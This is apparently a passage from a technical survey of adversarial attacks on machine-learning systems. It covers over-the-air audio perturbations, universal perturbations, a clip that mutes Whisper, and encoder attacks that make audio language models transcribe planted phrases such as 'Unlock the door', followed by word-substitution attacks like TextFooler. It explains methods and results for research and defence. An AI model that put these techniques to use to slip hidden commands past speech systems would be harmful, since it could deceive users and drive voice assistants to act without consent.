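A room impulse response is a filter that describes the echoes. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single very short click. Each sample of speech acts like a click of its own, so the recording is the sum of all their echoes. Computing this sum is called convolution:

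(h ∗ x)(n) = Σₘ h(m) · x(n − m)

Here x is the sound played, h the impulse response and n the number of the recorded sample. Suppose h = (1, 0, 0.5), so the direct sound arrives at full strength and an echo follows two samples later at half strength. If part of a perturbation is (4, −2, −3, 1), the microphone records (4, −2, −1, 0, −1.5, 0.5). The third value has shrunk from −3 to −1, the fourth has become 0, and the echo has added two values at the end. A real impulse response has thousands of values, and it changes when someone moves the microphone.

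A perturbation computed for one set of frame boundaries may also stop working if the recording starts a few milliseconds earlier or later. To prevent this, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi added random amounts of silence to the start of the recording while computing the perturbation, as earlier attackers had done (*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, 2023).

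### Optimising for many rooms at once

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works on average across many rooms. This method, expectation over transformation, comes from work on images, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. For audio, the attacker solves

minimise E[L(h ∗ (x + δ), t)], with h drawn at random from H

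H is a collection of room impulse responses, and E is the average over them. Computing the full average at every step would take too long, so the attacker usually samples one or a few responses, takes a gradient step and samples again.

The gradient through the convolution is easy to compute because the slope of recorded sample n with respect to played sample m is h(n − m). In the example above, raising the first played value by 1 raises the first recorded value by 1 and the third by 0.5.

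Averaging favours changes that help in most rooms. Suppose raising one sample lowers the loss by 3 in a small office but raises it by 4 in a hall. The average loss rises by 0.5, so the attacker lowers that sample instead, although this weakens the attack in the office. If raising another sample lowers the loss by 1 in both rooms, the attacker raises that sample. The resulting perturbation is usually louder than one made for a single file, because many of the most efficient changes work in only one room.

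### From simulated rooms to real ones

Qin and colleagues optimised perturbations over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them on 100 recordings in 100 other simulated rooms. These perturbations produced the target transcription 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly higher loudness cap. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Qin team's masked attack never produced it. Even unaltered speech was hard to recognise in these rooms, and Lingvo transcribed only 31% of sentences perfectly, compared with 59% when it received the audio files directly. Qin and colleagues did not achieve the attack through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

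Some attacks had already worked over the air, though they made more noise. In 2018, CommanderSong fooled Kaldi with commands hidden in songs, but the attackers had to adjust the attack to particular loudspeakers and recording devices. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, put its over-the-air SNR below 2 dB, so the perturbation had more than 63% as much energy as the song. About 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised that the words had changed.

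Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech by hiding three short phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in two four-second clips of music. They optimised the attack across 615 impulse responses recorded in real places, added random noise, and kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, where ordinary equipment distorts sound less.

With the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase in all ten plays of each of the six clips. It did the same when the researchers broadcast the clips by FM radio to a portable receiver in the same room. But for each combination of music and phrase, they had played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that always worked. The 100% success rate therefore applies to clips selected in the same setting, and a perturbation taken straight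 from the optimiser would probably do worse.

These perturbations were loud, with SNRs from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB. In the loudest case, the perturbation had about 95% as much energy as the music. Twenty-five people listened to each clip, and 32% to 56% of them heard something abnormal, which some compared to a bad phone connection. Nobody heard the phrase, and when listeners were shown eight possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one.

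The impulse responses mainly made the perturbation quieter. Without them, Yakura and Sakuma could still produce a working "hello world" in the classical clip using only the frequency limit and the added noise. But the SNR was −4.2 dB instead of 9.3 dB, which means the perturbation had about 22 times as much energy and was stronger than the music.

Szurley and Kolter also played their masked attack aloud, but in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. The speech and the perturbation came from separate loudspeakers 15 centimetres from the microphone. The attack reached the exact target in three of four trials when DeepSpeech used a language model. The trials show that a masked perturbation can survive a loudspeaker and a microphone, but they don't test the effect of an ordinary room.

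### Unknown rooms

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested full attacks on Kaldi in rooms that the attacker knew nothing about. They sampled simulated rooms between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, with reverberation times (how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB) of up to one second. For each condition, they computed 20 examples and discarded any that distorted too much to play. They played the rest five times each and counted how many produced the target without error.

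In a laboratory with the microphone about 3 metres from the loudspeaker, at most 5 of the 20 speech examples worked. Longer reverberation made the attack harder. The number of working examples depended on how much of the echo the simulation covered:

| Reverberation time of the lab | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
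| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Only the longest simulation worked in the most reverberant setting, but it took four times as long to compute and needed louder perturbations. Outside the laboratory, one or two of 20 examples worked in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. When furniture blocked the direct path, none worked in the lecture room or the meeting room, but one worked in the office with the loudspeaker outside an open door.

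At a success rate of 5% to 25%, a single example usually fails. That rate may still be enough for an attacker who can make many examples in advance and keep the best, the kind of attacker Schönherr and colleagues assumed in their study of real rooms.

They also reported that an attacker gains nothing from knowing the room. For speech, the general attack had a word error rate of 42% against the target, compared with 65% for the version adapted to the laboratory. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version produced six working examples, so the general attack was better only in its error rates.

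Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked a recogniser built with the SpeechBrain toolkit, using 50 recordings and four target sentences. At each step of the attack, a neural network generated eight new room impulse responses, so the attack couldn't adapt to a fixed set of rooms. In simulation, the transcripts came fairly close to the target sentences, with an average word error rate of 37%. In a real office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, the rate was 95% and no playback produced the exact target sentence. The rate was 98% at 2 metres and 99% at 3 metres.

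When Ettenhofer and colleagues limited the simulated reverberation times to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the range that suited the office best, 8.4% of plays produced "Please open the door" exactly. Two recordings that worked every time produced about half of these successes. They suspect that their simulation left out relevant effects, such as those of the loudspeaker and microphone. The gap between 37% and 95% is a good reason to treat success rates from simulated rooms, including those of Qin and colleagues, as optimistic.

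### Commands without an original recording

Some well-known attacks on voice assistants don't alter an existing recording, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. To make a hidden voice command, a technique from 2016, the attacker takes the features that a recogniser extracts from a spoken command and constructs a sound with similar features. The recogniser treats this sound as the command, but most people hear only noise, which may well make them suspicious.

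DolphinAttack, from 2017, sends spoken commands as ultrasound, at frequencies above 20,000 hertz that people can't hear. It works because the microphone's output includes a small component proportional to the square of the incoming sound. If tones at 30,000 and 31,000 hertz arrive together, squaring their sum produces a new tone at the difference, 1,000 hertz. An attacker can therefore shift a whole command up to ultrasound, and the microphone shifts it back down. The recogniser makes no mistake when it transcribes the command, because the command is present in its input. The attacker needs an ultrasound transmitter nearby and has to tune the signal to the target microphone.

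In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) first synthesised a sound that a recogniser transcribes as the command even without background audio, then searched for music to mask it. Attackers usually start with the music. They computed the sounds on a Kaldi model and sent them to commercial Chinese speech services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu without querying those services beforehand. The attack succeeded in 81.6% of cases without music and 69.3% with it. They report that it also worked through ordinary loudspeakers and phones. A sound that carries the features of the command seems to transfer much better than a faint perturbation, but it is also easier to hear, so it needed the music to hide it.

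### The conflict between hiding and surviving

A perturbation that only just fools the recogniser when supplied as a file is likely to fail when played in a room, because the room weakens part of it. A stronger perturbation is more likely to survive, but it is harder to keep below the masking threshold.

A masked perturbation can stay inaudible when played in a room. Qin and colleagues point out that a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same amount at each frequency. A perturbation 5 dB below the masking threshold therefore stays roughly 5 dB below it, provided that most of the echo falls within one analysis window. The perturbation is still hard to hide, because it has to be louder to begin with.

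When Qin and colleagues added masking to the attack they had optimised over simulated rooms, its success rate fell from 63% to 50%. In a listening test, 83% of listeners still heard noise in the masked examples and 100% in the unmasked ones, compared with 23% for their masked attack on audio files and 6% for unaltered speech.

The results in real rooms are similar. In the laboratory, masking cut the number of working Imperio examples from 5 of 20 to none with the two shorter simulations. With the longest one, two worked with or without masking, though masking roughly doubled the word error rate. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 25 people judged whether single clips were clean. They accepted 82% of the originals, 36% of the masked examples, 6% of those masked and optimised over rooms, and 2% of those only optimised over rooms.

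But masking doesn't always weaken an attack. In simulated rooms, Ettenhofer and colleagues got closer to the target with a masking penalty (26% word error rate) than with a penalty on the L2 norm (37%). This is probably because the masking penalty lets the attacker add far more energy where the speech covers it. The average SNR was 15.6 dB with the L2 penalty and 3.6 dB with the masking penalty, which means the masked perturbation had about 16 times as much energy. Masking can therefore help an attack survive better than a limit on total loudness does, but making the perturbation truly inaudible still makes the attack less successful.

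### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) tried the full combination on wav2vec 2.0, using a small portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone. Every step of the attack used more than 700 simulated rooms at once, along with random time shifts and a filter that imitated the equipment. Protopopov then played each finished example ten times.

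| Version | Exact target without masking | Exact target with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0% | 40% |
| No equipment filter | 0% | 20% |
| No time shifts | 0% | 10% |
| No simulated rooms | 0% | 0% |

Masking may not be why the attack went from useless to working four times out of ten. The search began without a masking penalty and raised its weight only after the attack had worked in every simulated room. The example without masking took one hour to compute and the masked one 11.5 hours, so the extra optimisation could explain the improvement. A fair test would run the unmasked attack for just as long. Each percentage also comes from only ten plays of a single example.

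The masked example still sounded noisy. Its penalty weight had reached only 0.15, short of the planned 1. The number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with the weight, and Protopopov stopped because 10,000 steps already took two days.

Attacks that accept any wrong transcript have done much better. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a recording's features rather than its sound wave. They compute the features with WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, and change them by at most 10% of their overall size. A second network, called a vocoder, then turns the altered features back into speech. The attacker follows the gradient through a small Whisper model and the vocoder to make the correct transcript less likely. Extra terms in the loss discourage jumpy features and high-pitched artefacts.

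The recogniser's word error rate was 78% on 100 altered sentences played through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded with smartphones, compared with 7% for unaltered sentences played the same way. When the recogniser was given audio files directly, the attack produced an error rate of 75%, so playback seems to have weakened it little or not at all, although the recordings were different. This is plausible because the attack changes the speech sounds themselves, and those changes should survive in a room where speech remains intelligible.

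Ten volunteers found 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5%. The playback test covered three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. The main limitation is that the attack was untargeted. The results show that a recogniser's transcript of a played-back recording can differ greatly from what people hear, but not that an attacker can choose what the recogniser writes.

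Attacks on other speech systems also use masking. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that hidden perturbations made four noise-removal models produce unintelligible speech. Its attack uses PGD with the masking threshold as a hard limit instead of a penalty. In the three-bin example above, each projection would cut the perturbation from 52 to 45 dB in bin 2 and from 31 to 30 dB in bin 3. Its over-the-air tests were simulations. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests perturbations allowed to exceed the threshold by 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB, much as the attack on Kaldi did in 2018.

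*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies expectation over transformation to music that misleads a translation system. At each step, the method mixes in real speech and sometimes applies a random impulse response. The physical tests played the audio through a consumer loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone and an iPhone 12.

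In the experiments by Protopopov and by Liao and colleagues, a laptop or phone recorded the attack, and the recogniser ran separately on the recording. These experiments do not show that a phone's own voice assistant would obey the attack. Home assistants often combine the signals from several microphones and remove noise before recognition. Szurley and Kolter expected such processing to weaken their attack severely. An attacker would have to include it in the simulation, along with the room.

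## One perturbation for many recordings, and attacks on large speech models

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs the finished recording and then minutes to an hour of computing to make one adversarial example, so it can't be used on live speech and is slow for altering thousands of files. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes one sound in advance and combines it with whatever people say.

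### Training one sound on many recordings

To train the sound, the attacker collects recordings x₁ to x_J and solves

minimise Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

L is low when the recogniser makes the mistake the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, L can be minus the CTC loss of the correct transcript. The attacker uses gradient descent on the waveform, as in an attack on a single recording, but adds up the gradients from a batch of recordings before each change to δ. The attacker then clips every sample of δ to the range between −ε and ε. This is expectation over transformation, with recordings varied instead of rooms.

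In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built a single perturbation one recording at a time. Their algorithm adds the current perturbation to a recording and compares the transcript with the original one. If the number of wrong characters is less than half the original transcript's length, the algorithm searches for the smallest extra sound that raises the errors above that level, adds it to the perturbation and clips the total. It repeats this across the recordings until the perturbation works on enough speech from a separate set.

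Adjusting the perturbation for one recording at a time can undo progress on the others. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) compared a greedy method that works this way with one that minimises a single loss over a batch of recordings, testing both on networks that classify sounds. The batch method succeeded more often when the attacker had few recordings to train on, and it could work with just one.

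Neekhara and colleagues trained a single perturbation on 5,000 recordings to attack DeepSpeech. They then tried the same perturbation on a recogniser with a different design, based on WaveNet. They counted an attack as successful only if the number of wrong characters was more than half the length of the original transcript.

| Mean loudness relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
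|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

At −32 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 2.4% of the speech's peak. Carlini and Wagner needed a similar level for a single recording, but their task was harder because they had to make the model output a chosen sentence. Between the last two rows, the attack's success rate stopped rising on DeepSpeech but rose by half on WaveNet, so some of the transfer may come from loudness alone.

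### Guessing the words to come

A universal perturbation does not depend on what the speaker is saying. Xie and colleagues tried to improve on this for live speech by predicting the next words. In their 2026 attack, wav2vec 2.0 transcribes the first one to four seconds, and the language model Llama 3 8B continues the text by up to 15 tokens. A generator network uses the audio so far and this text to produce a perturbation for a three-second stretch of upcoming speech. The perturbation has 1% of the energy of the speech it covers.

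The table shows word error rates, averaged over the four opening lengths tested. The delay is the gap between the last speech the attacker heard and the start of the perturbation. Without an attack, the error rate was 2%.

| Delay | Universal perturbation | Generator, sound only | Generator, sound and text | PGD on the full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
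| 0.5 seconds | 13.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| 1 second | 12.2% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 12.8% |

The best results, including the 36% maximum, assume no delay. But the language model alone took about 0.65 seconds on their hardware, so the lower two rows are more realistic. In those rows, using the text as well as the sound improves the generator's result by only 2 or 3 percentage points, and the full attack beats the universal perturbation by about 5 points.

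It is also unclear why the text helps. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with a transcript of the actual next words, the error rate with no delay fell from 27.9% to 17.9%, even though correct information should help the attack at least as much as a guess. They trained with a fixed random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. PGD had access to the whole recording and still did worse than the generator, which suggests that its 40 steps were too few to show what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

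### A short clip that silences Whisper

An attacker can play a short clip before someone speaks instead of adding sound while they talk. The clip then has to affect how the model treats all the speech that follows. This is possible with a sequence-to-sequence model such as Whisper, because its decoder can draw on any part of the recording when it chooses a token.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a clip of 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, that made Whisper return an empty transcript. Whisper's vocabulary includes special tokens that stand for no word. One of them marks the end of the text, and the model normally writes it after the last word. If the model writes it first, the transcript is empty. The attacker therefore solves

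minimise −Σⱼ log P(first token = end of text | clip followed by xⱼ)

and clips every sample to 2% of full scale after each step.

Suppose the end-of-text token has probability 0.9 on one recording, 0.5 on a second and 0.1 on a third, giving losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Raising the probability by 0.01 lowers the first loss by about 0.01, the second by 0.02 and the third by 0.10. The summed loss therefore falls most when the clip improves on recordings that Whisper still transcribes, so minimising it pushes the clip towards working on nearly all recordings.

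Raina and colleagues trained a separate clip for each model on 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and tested each clip on 2,939 others. The table shows how often the transcript was empty. The last column gives the range of this rate when the multilingual models translated French, German, Russian and Korean speech into English.

| Model | Parameters | English-only version | Multilingual version | Multilingual, translating |
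|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% | 94–100% |
| Base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% | 8–73% |
| Small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% | 39–66% |
| Medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% | 11–51% |

Model size made little difference to the attack's success on English transcription, although the largest model tested was half the size of the largest Whisper model. A random clip of the same length had no effect. The trained clips also worked on TED talks, BBC television and short sentences read by volunteers, with success rates of at least 92% for every model.

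Translation was a much harder test for all models except the smallest. It changed both the task and the language of the speech, so either could explain the drop. Testing transcription of French or Korean would separate the two effects.

### How the clip works

The end-of-text token has no natural sound because no one speaks it, and the clip acts as an artificial one. To check this, Raina and colleagues used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly the probability of the first token depended on each part of the recording. For the tiny multilingual model, the gradient's average size was 835 for the clip and 5 for the speech when the attack succeeded, and 101 and 192 when it failed. They also found that Whisper's built-in speech detector never reported an absence of speech, so the clip doesn't work by making the recording seem silent.

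Muting Whisper is much easier than making it write a chosen sentence, because only the first token has to change. Olivier and Raj found that token especially hard to change, but here the attacker can use the whole clip to change it. DeepSpeech can't be muted by changing one token, because an empty transcript requires a blank or a space in every frame.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. The recordings that the medium multilingual model still transcribed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for those it didn't. Even when the attack failed, the clip shortened the transcripts to 25 words on average, mostly by making the model leave words out.

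The clip seems to depend on fine acoustic detail. Liao and colleagues found that a small Whisper model's word error rate with the clip fell from 99.5% to 7.5% when a filter removed high frequencies. Unaltered speech had an error rate of 6.5% with the same filter. Raina and colleagues expect people to hear the clip as brief static, but they base this on its spectrum, not a listening test.

An attacker can also suppress the end token that stops a model's output. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate perturbation for each recording, which made three speech models keep generating up to their length limit in 83% to 87% of cases.

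### Models that join an audio encoder to a language model

Many newer systems answer questions about a recording instead of only transcribing it. An audio encoder, often taken from Whisper, turns the recording into a series of vectors. A language model reads these vectors together with a text prompt and writes a reply. Research on attacking multimodal language models has concentrated on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

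The language model receives the sound only through the encoder's vectors, so an attacker who controls those vectors doesn't need the language model's parameters. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, a model with seven billion parameters and an encoder from Whisper. They used a speech synthesiser to say the target phrase and recorded the encoder's output. They then trained one perturbation to make the encoder's output for any recording point in the same direction:

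L = (1/T) Σₜ (1 − cos(aₜ, bₜ))

Here aₜ is the encoder's vector for frame t of the altered recording, bₜ is the vector for the same frame of the target, and T is the number of frames. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths.

Suppose that in the first of two frames the target is (1, 0) and the current vector is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. In the second, the target is (0, 1) and the current vector is (0, 2), so the cosine is 1 and the loss is 0. The average loss is 0.2, and the attacker can lower it only by turning the first vector toward its target. Because the loss compares the vectors frame by frame, it forces the output to follow the target phrase in order.

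Ziv and colleagues capped their perturbation at 2% of full scale, the same as the Whisper clip, but added it to the speech. They tested each target on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections and counted a success only when the model's transcript matched the target, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation. The average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen", even though they accepted alternative spellings of "Qwen". Random noise with the same cap never produced a target.

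The attack is also quick to train. A thousand training steps took about two minutes on one workstation graphics card, so the full 30,000 steps take about an hour. An attack that computes gradients through the whole model took seven and a half minutes per thousand steps. The comparison doesn't show which attack succeeds more often, because it covers only training time.

These results show that the model transcribed words nobody had said, but not that an assistant would act on them. Ziv and colleagues also tested only one model, through its own encoder, and did not ask people whether they could hear the perturbation.

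Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked models that answer questions about videos with sound. They trained one perturbation for the soundtrack and left the picture and the question unchanged. The attack was untargeted, and they counted how many correct answers became wrong. The table compares some of the losses they tried on the model VideoLLaMA2. Its last column converts their signal-to-noise figures into approximate energy ratios.

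| What the attacker tries to change | Success rate | Energy of the perturbation relative to the soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | 14 times |
| Output of the audio encoder | 89.1% | 1.5 times |
| Weight the model gives to the sound | 56.2% | 0.9 times |
| All six losses together | 96.0% | 4 times |

The 96% attack therefore used a perturbation much stronger than the soundtrack. Hussain and colleagues describe the distortion from some of their losses as low, because LPIPS gave small distances between pictures of the sound's spectrum. But LPIPS reflects how people judge images, so it is weak evidence about what they hear.

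Attacking the encoder worked far better than attacking the final answer, which fits the results on Qwen2-Audio. Part of the gap may be because attacks on the final answer take longer to train. The table compares all the losses after the same amount of training, and with much longer training, attacks on the final answer exceeded 80% in some runs.

The perturbation was also less universal than the Whisper clip. The version with a 96.0% success rate on one set of videos succeeded on 13.8% of questions about musical performances. An encoder attack trained on the musical performances succeeded on 89.1% of those questions but had a 2.3% success rate on the first set.

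### Attacking a model without its parameters

Anyone can download Whisper, so a service that runs it unchanged gives the attacker white-box access. Raina and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a clip for the tiny models and about eight hours for the medium ones. A model that its owner has altered or kept secret is harder to attack, because the attacker has to rely on transfer.

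A privately fine-tuned version of a public model is the easiest target. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations that produced an average word error rate of about 136% on the public models and 92.6% on the private versions, so fine-tuning weakened the attack but left it very damaging. Models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of data were still vulnerable. Nafez and colleagues also trained private models to resist perturbations computed on the public version. In tests on Polish and Portuguese, an attacker who trained a substitute model the same way on other data still raised the error rate to between 37% and 49%.

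The muting clip, by contrast, doesn't transfer even within the Whisper family. Raina and colleagues tried clips made for the tiny and medium multilingual models on the other sizes, and none produced an empty transcript. They suggest that each model has its own artificial sound for the end-of-text token. Ordinary words have real sounds, so their positions relative to each other are roughly the same in every model, while the end-of-text token has no real sound and its position can vary.

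Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In four of the six pairs of multilingual models, the token's position varied no more than their threshold for ordinary words, yet clips still failed to transfer. Training one clip on several models at once helped a little, but even the best clips worked on only two of the models used in training.

Whether an attack on one architecture also disrupts another depends on what the attacker changes. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 had almost no effect on a small Whisper model, and they concluded that such attacks don't transfer between CTC and sequence-to-sequence recognisers. Liao and colleagues, however, achieved transfer in the opposite direction. Recordings they had altered to fool a small Whisper model produced word error rates of 75% on that model, 53% on the large Whisper model, 42% on wav2vec 2.0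 and 40% on HuBERT.

Direction alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because most of the waveform attacks that Liao and colleagues computed on the same Whisper model transferred poorly to the CTC recognisers. Their own attack changes the speech sounds, which all recognisers rely on, while faint waveform noise can exploit details of a single network.

There is only weak evidence on whether attacks transfer between models that join an encoder to a language model. The perturbations that kept speech models generating succeeded in only 7% to 13% of cases on models other than the one they were made for. Hussain and colleagues report that success fell from 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2 to 4.6% and 3.6% on two Qwen models. But they tested an attack based on the loss on the final answer, which had hardly worked even on VideoLLaMA2, so there was little success to transfer. Their encoder attack lowered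 the cosine similarity between original and altered outputs to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder and to no less than 0.62 on the other encoders. This suggests a weaker effect on those encoders, but it doesn't show how many answers would change.

Making an unknown model produce chosen words is harder than disrupting it. Ziv and colleagues produced chosen words without the language model's parameters, but they had the exact encoder. The results of Nafez and colleagues suggest that a perturbation computed on a public encoder could still disrupt a system that uses a version fine-tuned on a company's own data. It is an open question whether the perturbation could also make that system write "Unlock the door", because the encoder's output would have to match the target closely in every frame.

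## Attacks that replace words using only the classifier's answers

A word is either replaced or not, so an attacker can't take a small step along a gradient. Some attackers use gradients anyway, as the next section describes, but many submit altered texts and keep the replacements that push the classifier toward a wrong answer. In 2019, one such attack reduced a strong classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about three words in each.

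The attacker has to decide which words to change, which replacements to allow and in what order to try them. Trying every combination is impossible, since a review with ten replaceable words and 50 possible replacements for each has 51¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, versions, counting the option of leaving each word as it is. Going through the words one at a time takes at most 500 queries for the replacements, but it can miss versions that work only when several words change together. The list of allowed replacements serves as the set S from the first section, because it determines which texts count as unchanged.

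### How TextFooler works

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs the classifier's confidence in each label but not its parameters. It begins by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the confidence in the correct label falls:

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w)

X is the text, y is its correct label, and F_y is the classifier's confidence in that label. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking.

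In this invented example, a classifier labels the review "funny and moving film with a weak ending" positive with a confidence of 0.90.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| weak | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Deleting "moving" changes the classifier's answer to negative, so the word's importance also includes the rise in the score for "negative" from 0.10 to 0.55. TextFooler skips very common words such as "and", "with" and "a" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

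TextFooler then looks for replacements for "moving". Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so it takes up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of "moving". Opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" occur in similar sentences, so ordinary embeddings often place them close together. Jin and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

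Suppose this gives "touching", "stirring", "poignant", "shifting" and "relocation". TextFooler drops "relocation" because it is a noun and "moving" is an adjective here. It also compares the whole altered review with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector. "Shifting" makes the two vectors too different, so TextFooler drops it too.

The attacker now queries the classifier with the three remaining words. Confidence in "positive" is 0.84 with "touching", 0.71 with "stirring" and 0.62 with "poignant". None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "poignant", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "funny". With "poignant" in place, "humorous" gives 0.58, "amusing" 0.47 and "comical" 0.41. Both "amusing" and "comical" change the label to negative. TextFooler picks whichever of the two keeps the sentence closer to the original,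 say "amusing", even though "comical" lowers the confidence further.

The result is "amusing and poignant film with a weak ending", which the classifier labels negative. The attack changed two of the eight words and took 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and six for the replacements.

This is a greedy search because it settles each word in turn and never goes back. The number of queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

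### Results on BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers can train further for a particular task. Jin and colleagues attacked a version with 110 million parameters on 1,000 test examples per task.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
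| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The attack had to change more words in the long film reviews than in the short ones, about 13 compared with three, but these made up a smaller share of the text. It was least successful on fake news, because it could easily make a real article look fake but could seldom make a fake one look real.

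The attack is effective mostly because it chooses the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on the short film reviews, and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on news topics. BERT's answer evidently depends on a few words in each text, and changing the others has little effect.

The attack's success also depends on how similar the altered text must be to the original. Without the sentence-similarity check, accuracy on the short reviews fell to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries and fewer changed words. The drop to 11.5% is therefore specific to one similarity threshold. It also includes texts in which the replacement was a poor synonym. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing the ransom money.

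Texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another. BERT still correctly labelled 88% to 90% of the long film reviews that had fooled one of two older networks. On SNLI, where texts are much shorter, models correctly labelled between 49% and 68% of another model's adversarial examples. To get reliable results on long reviews, an attacker therefore has to query the target model itself instead of a substitute.

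### Searching with a population of texts

A greedy search doesn't revisit its early choices, so it can miss a better combination. In the invented review, TextFooler kept "poignant" because it lowered the confidence more than "stirring" did. It would therefore never try "amusing and stirring", even though that pair might have worked better than any pair that includes "poignant".

Alzantot and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2018 with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that other attackers used on wrinkled images and speech. The algorithm starts with copies of the text that each have one word replaced, and favours those for which the classifier is most confident in the wrong label. To make a new copy, it takes each word at random from one of two favoured copies and then replaces one more word. Good replacements found in different copies can therefore end up in the same text. The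 algorithm chooses replacements from a word's near neighbours in word embeddings and uses a language model to discard those that don't fit the surrounding words.

This wider search did not do better than the greedy one. According to Jin and colleagues, the genetic attack fooled a recurrent network on 97.0% of long film reviews by changing 14.7% of the words, while TextFooler fooled one on 99.7% by changing 5.1%. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded in 70.0% of cases and TextFooler in 95.8%. These comparisons use published results, so the networks may not have been identical. The genetic attack probably changes more words because it picks them largely by chance, while TextFooler starts with those that matter most.

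*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares GAversary, a 2026 version of genetic search, with BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT. In one film review, GAversary changed two more words than BAE, but its replacements were closer in meaning to the original words. It replaced "powerful" with "emphatic", while BAE replaced it with "short".

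### Weighing importance against available synonyms

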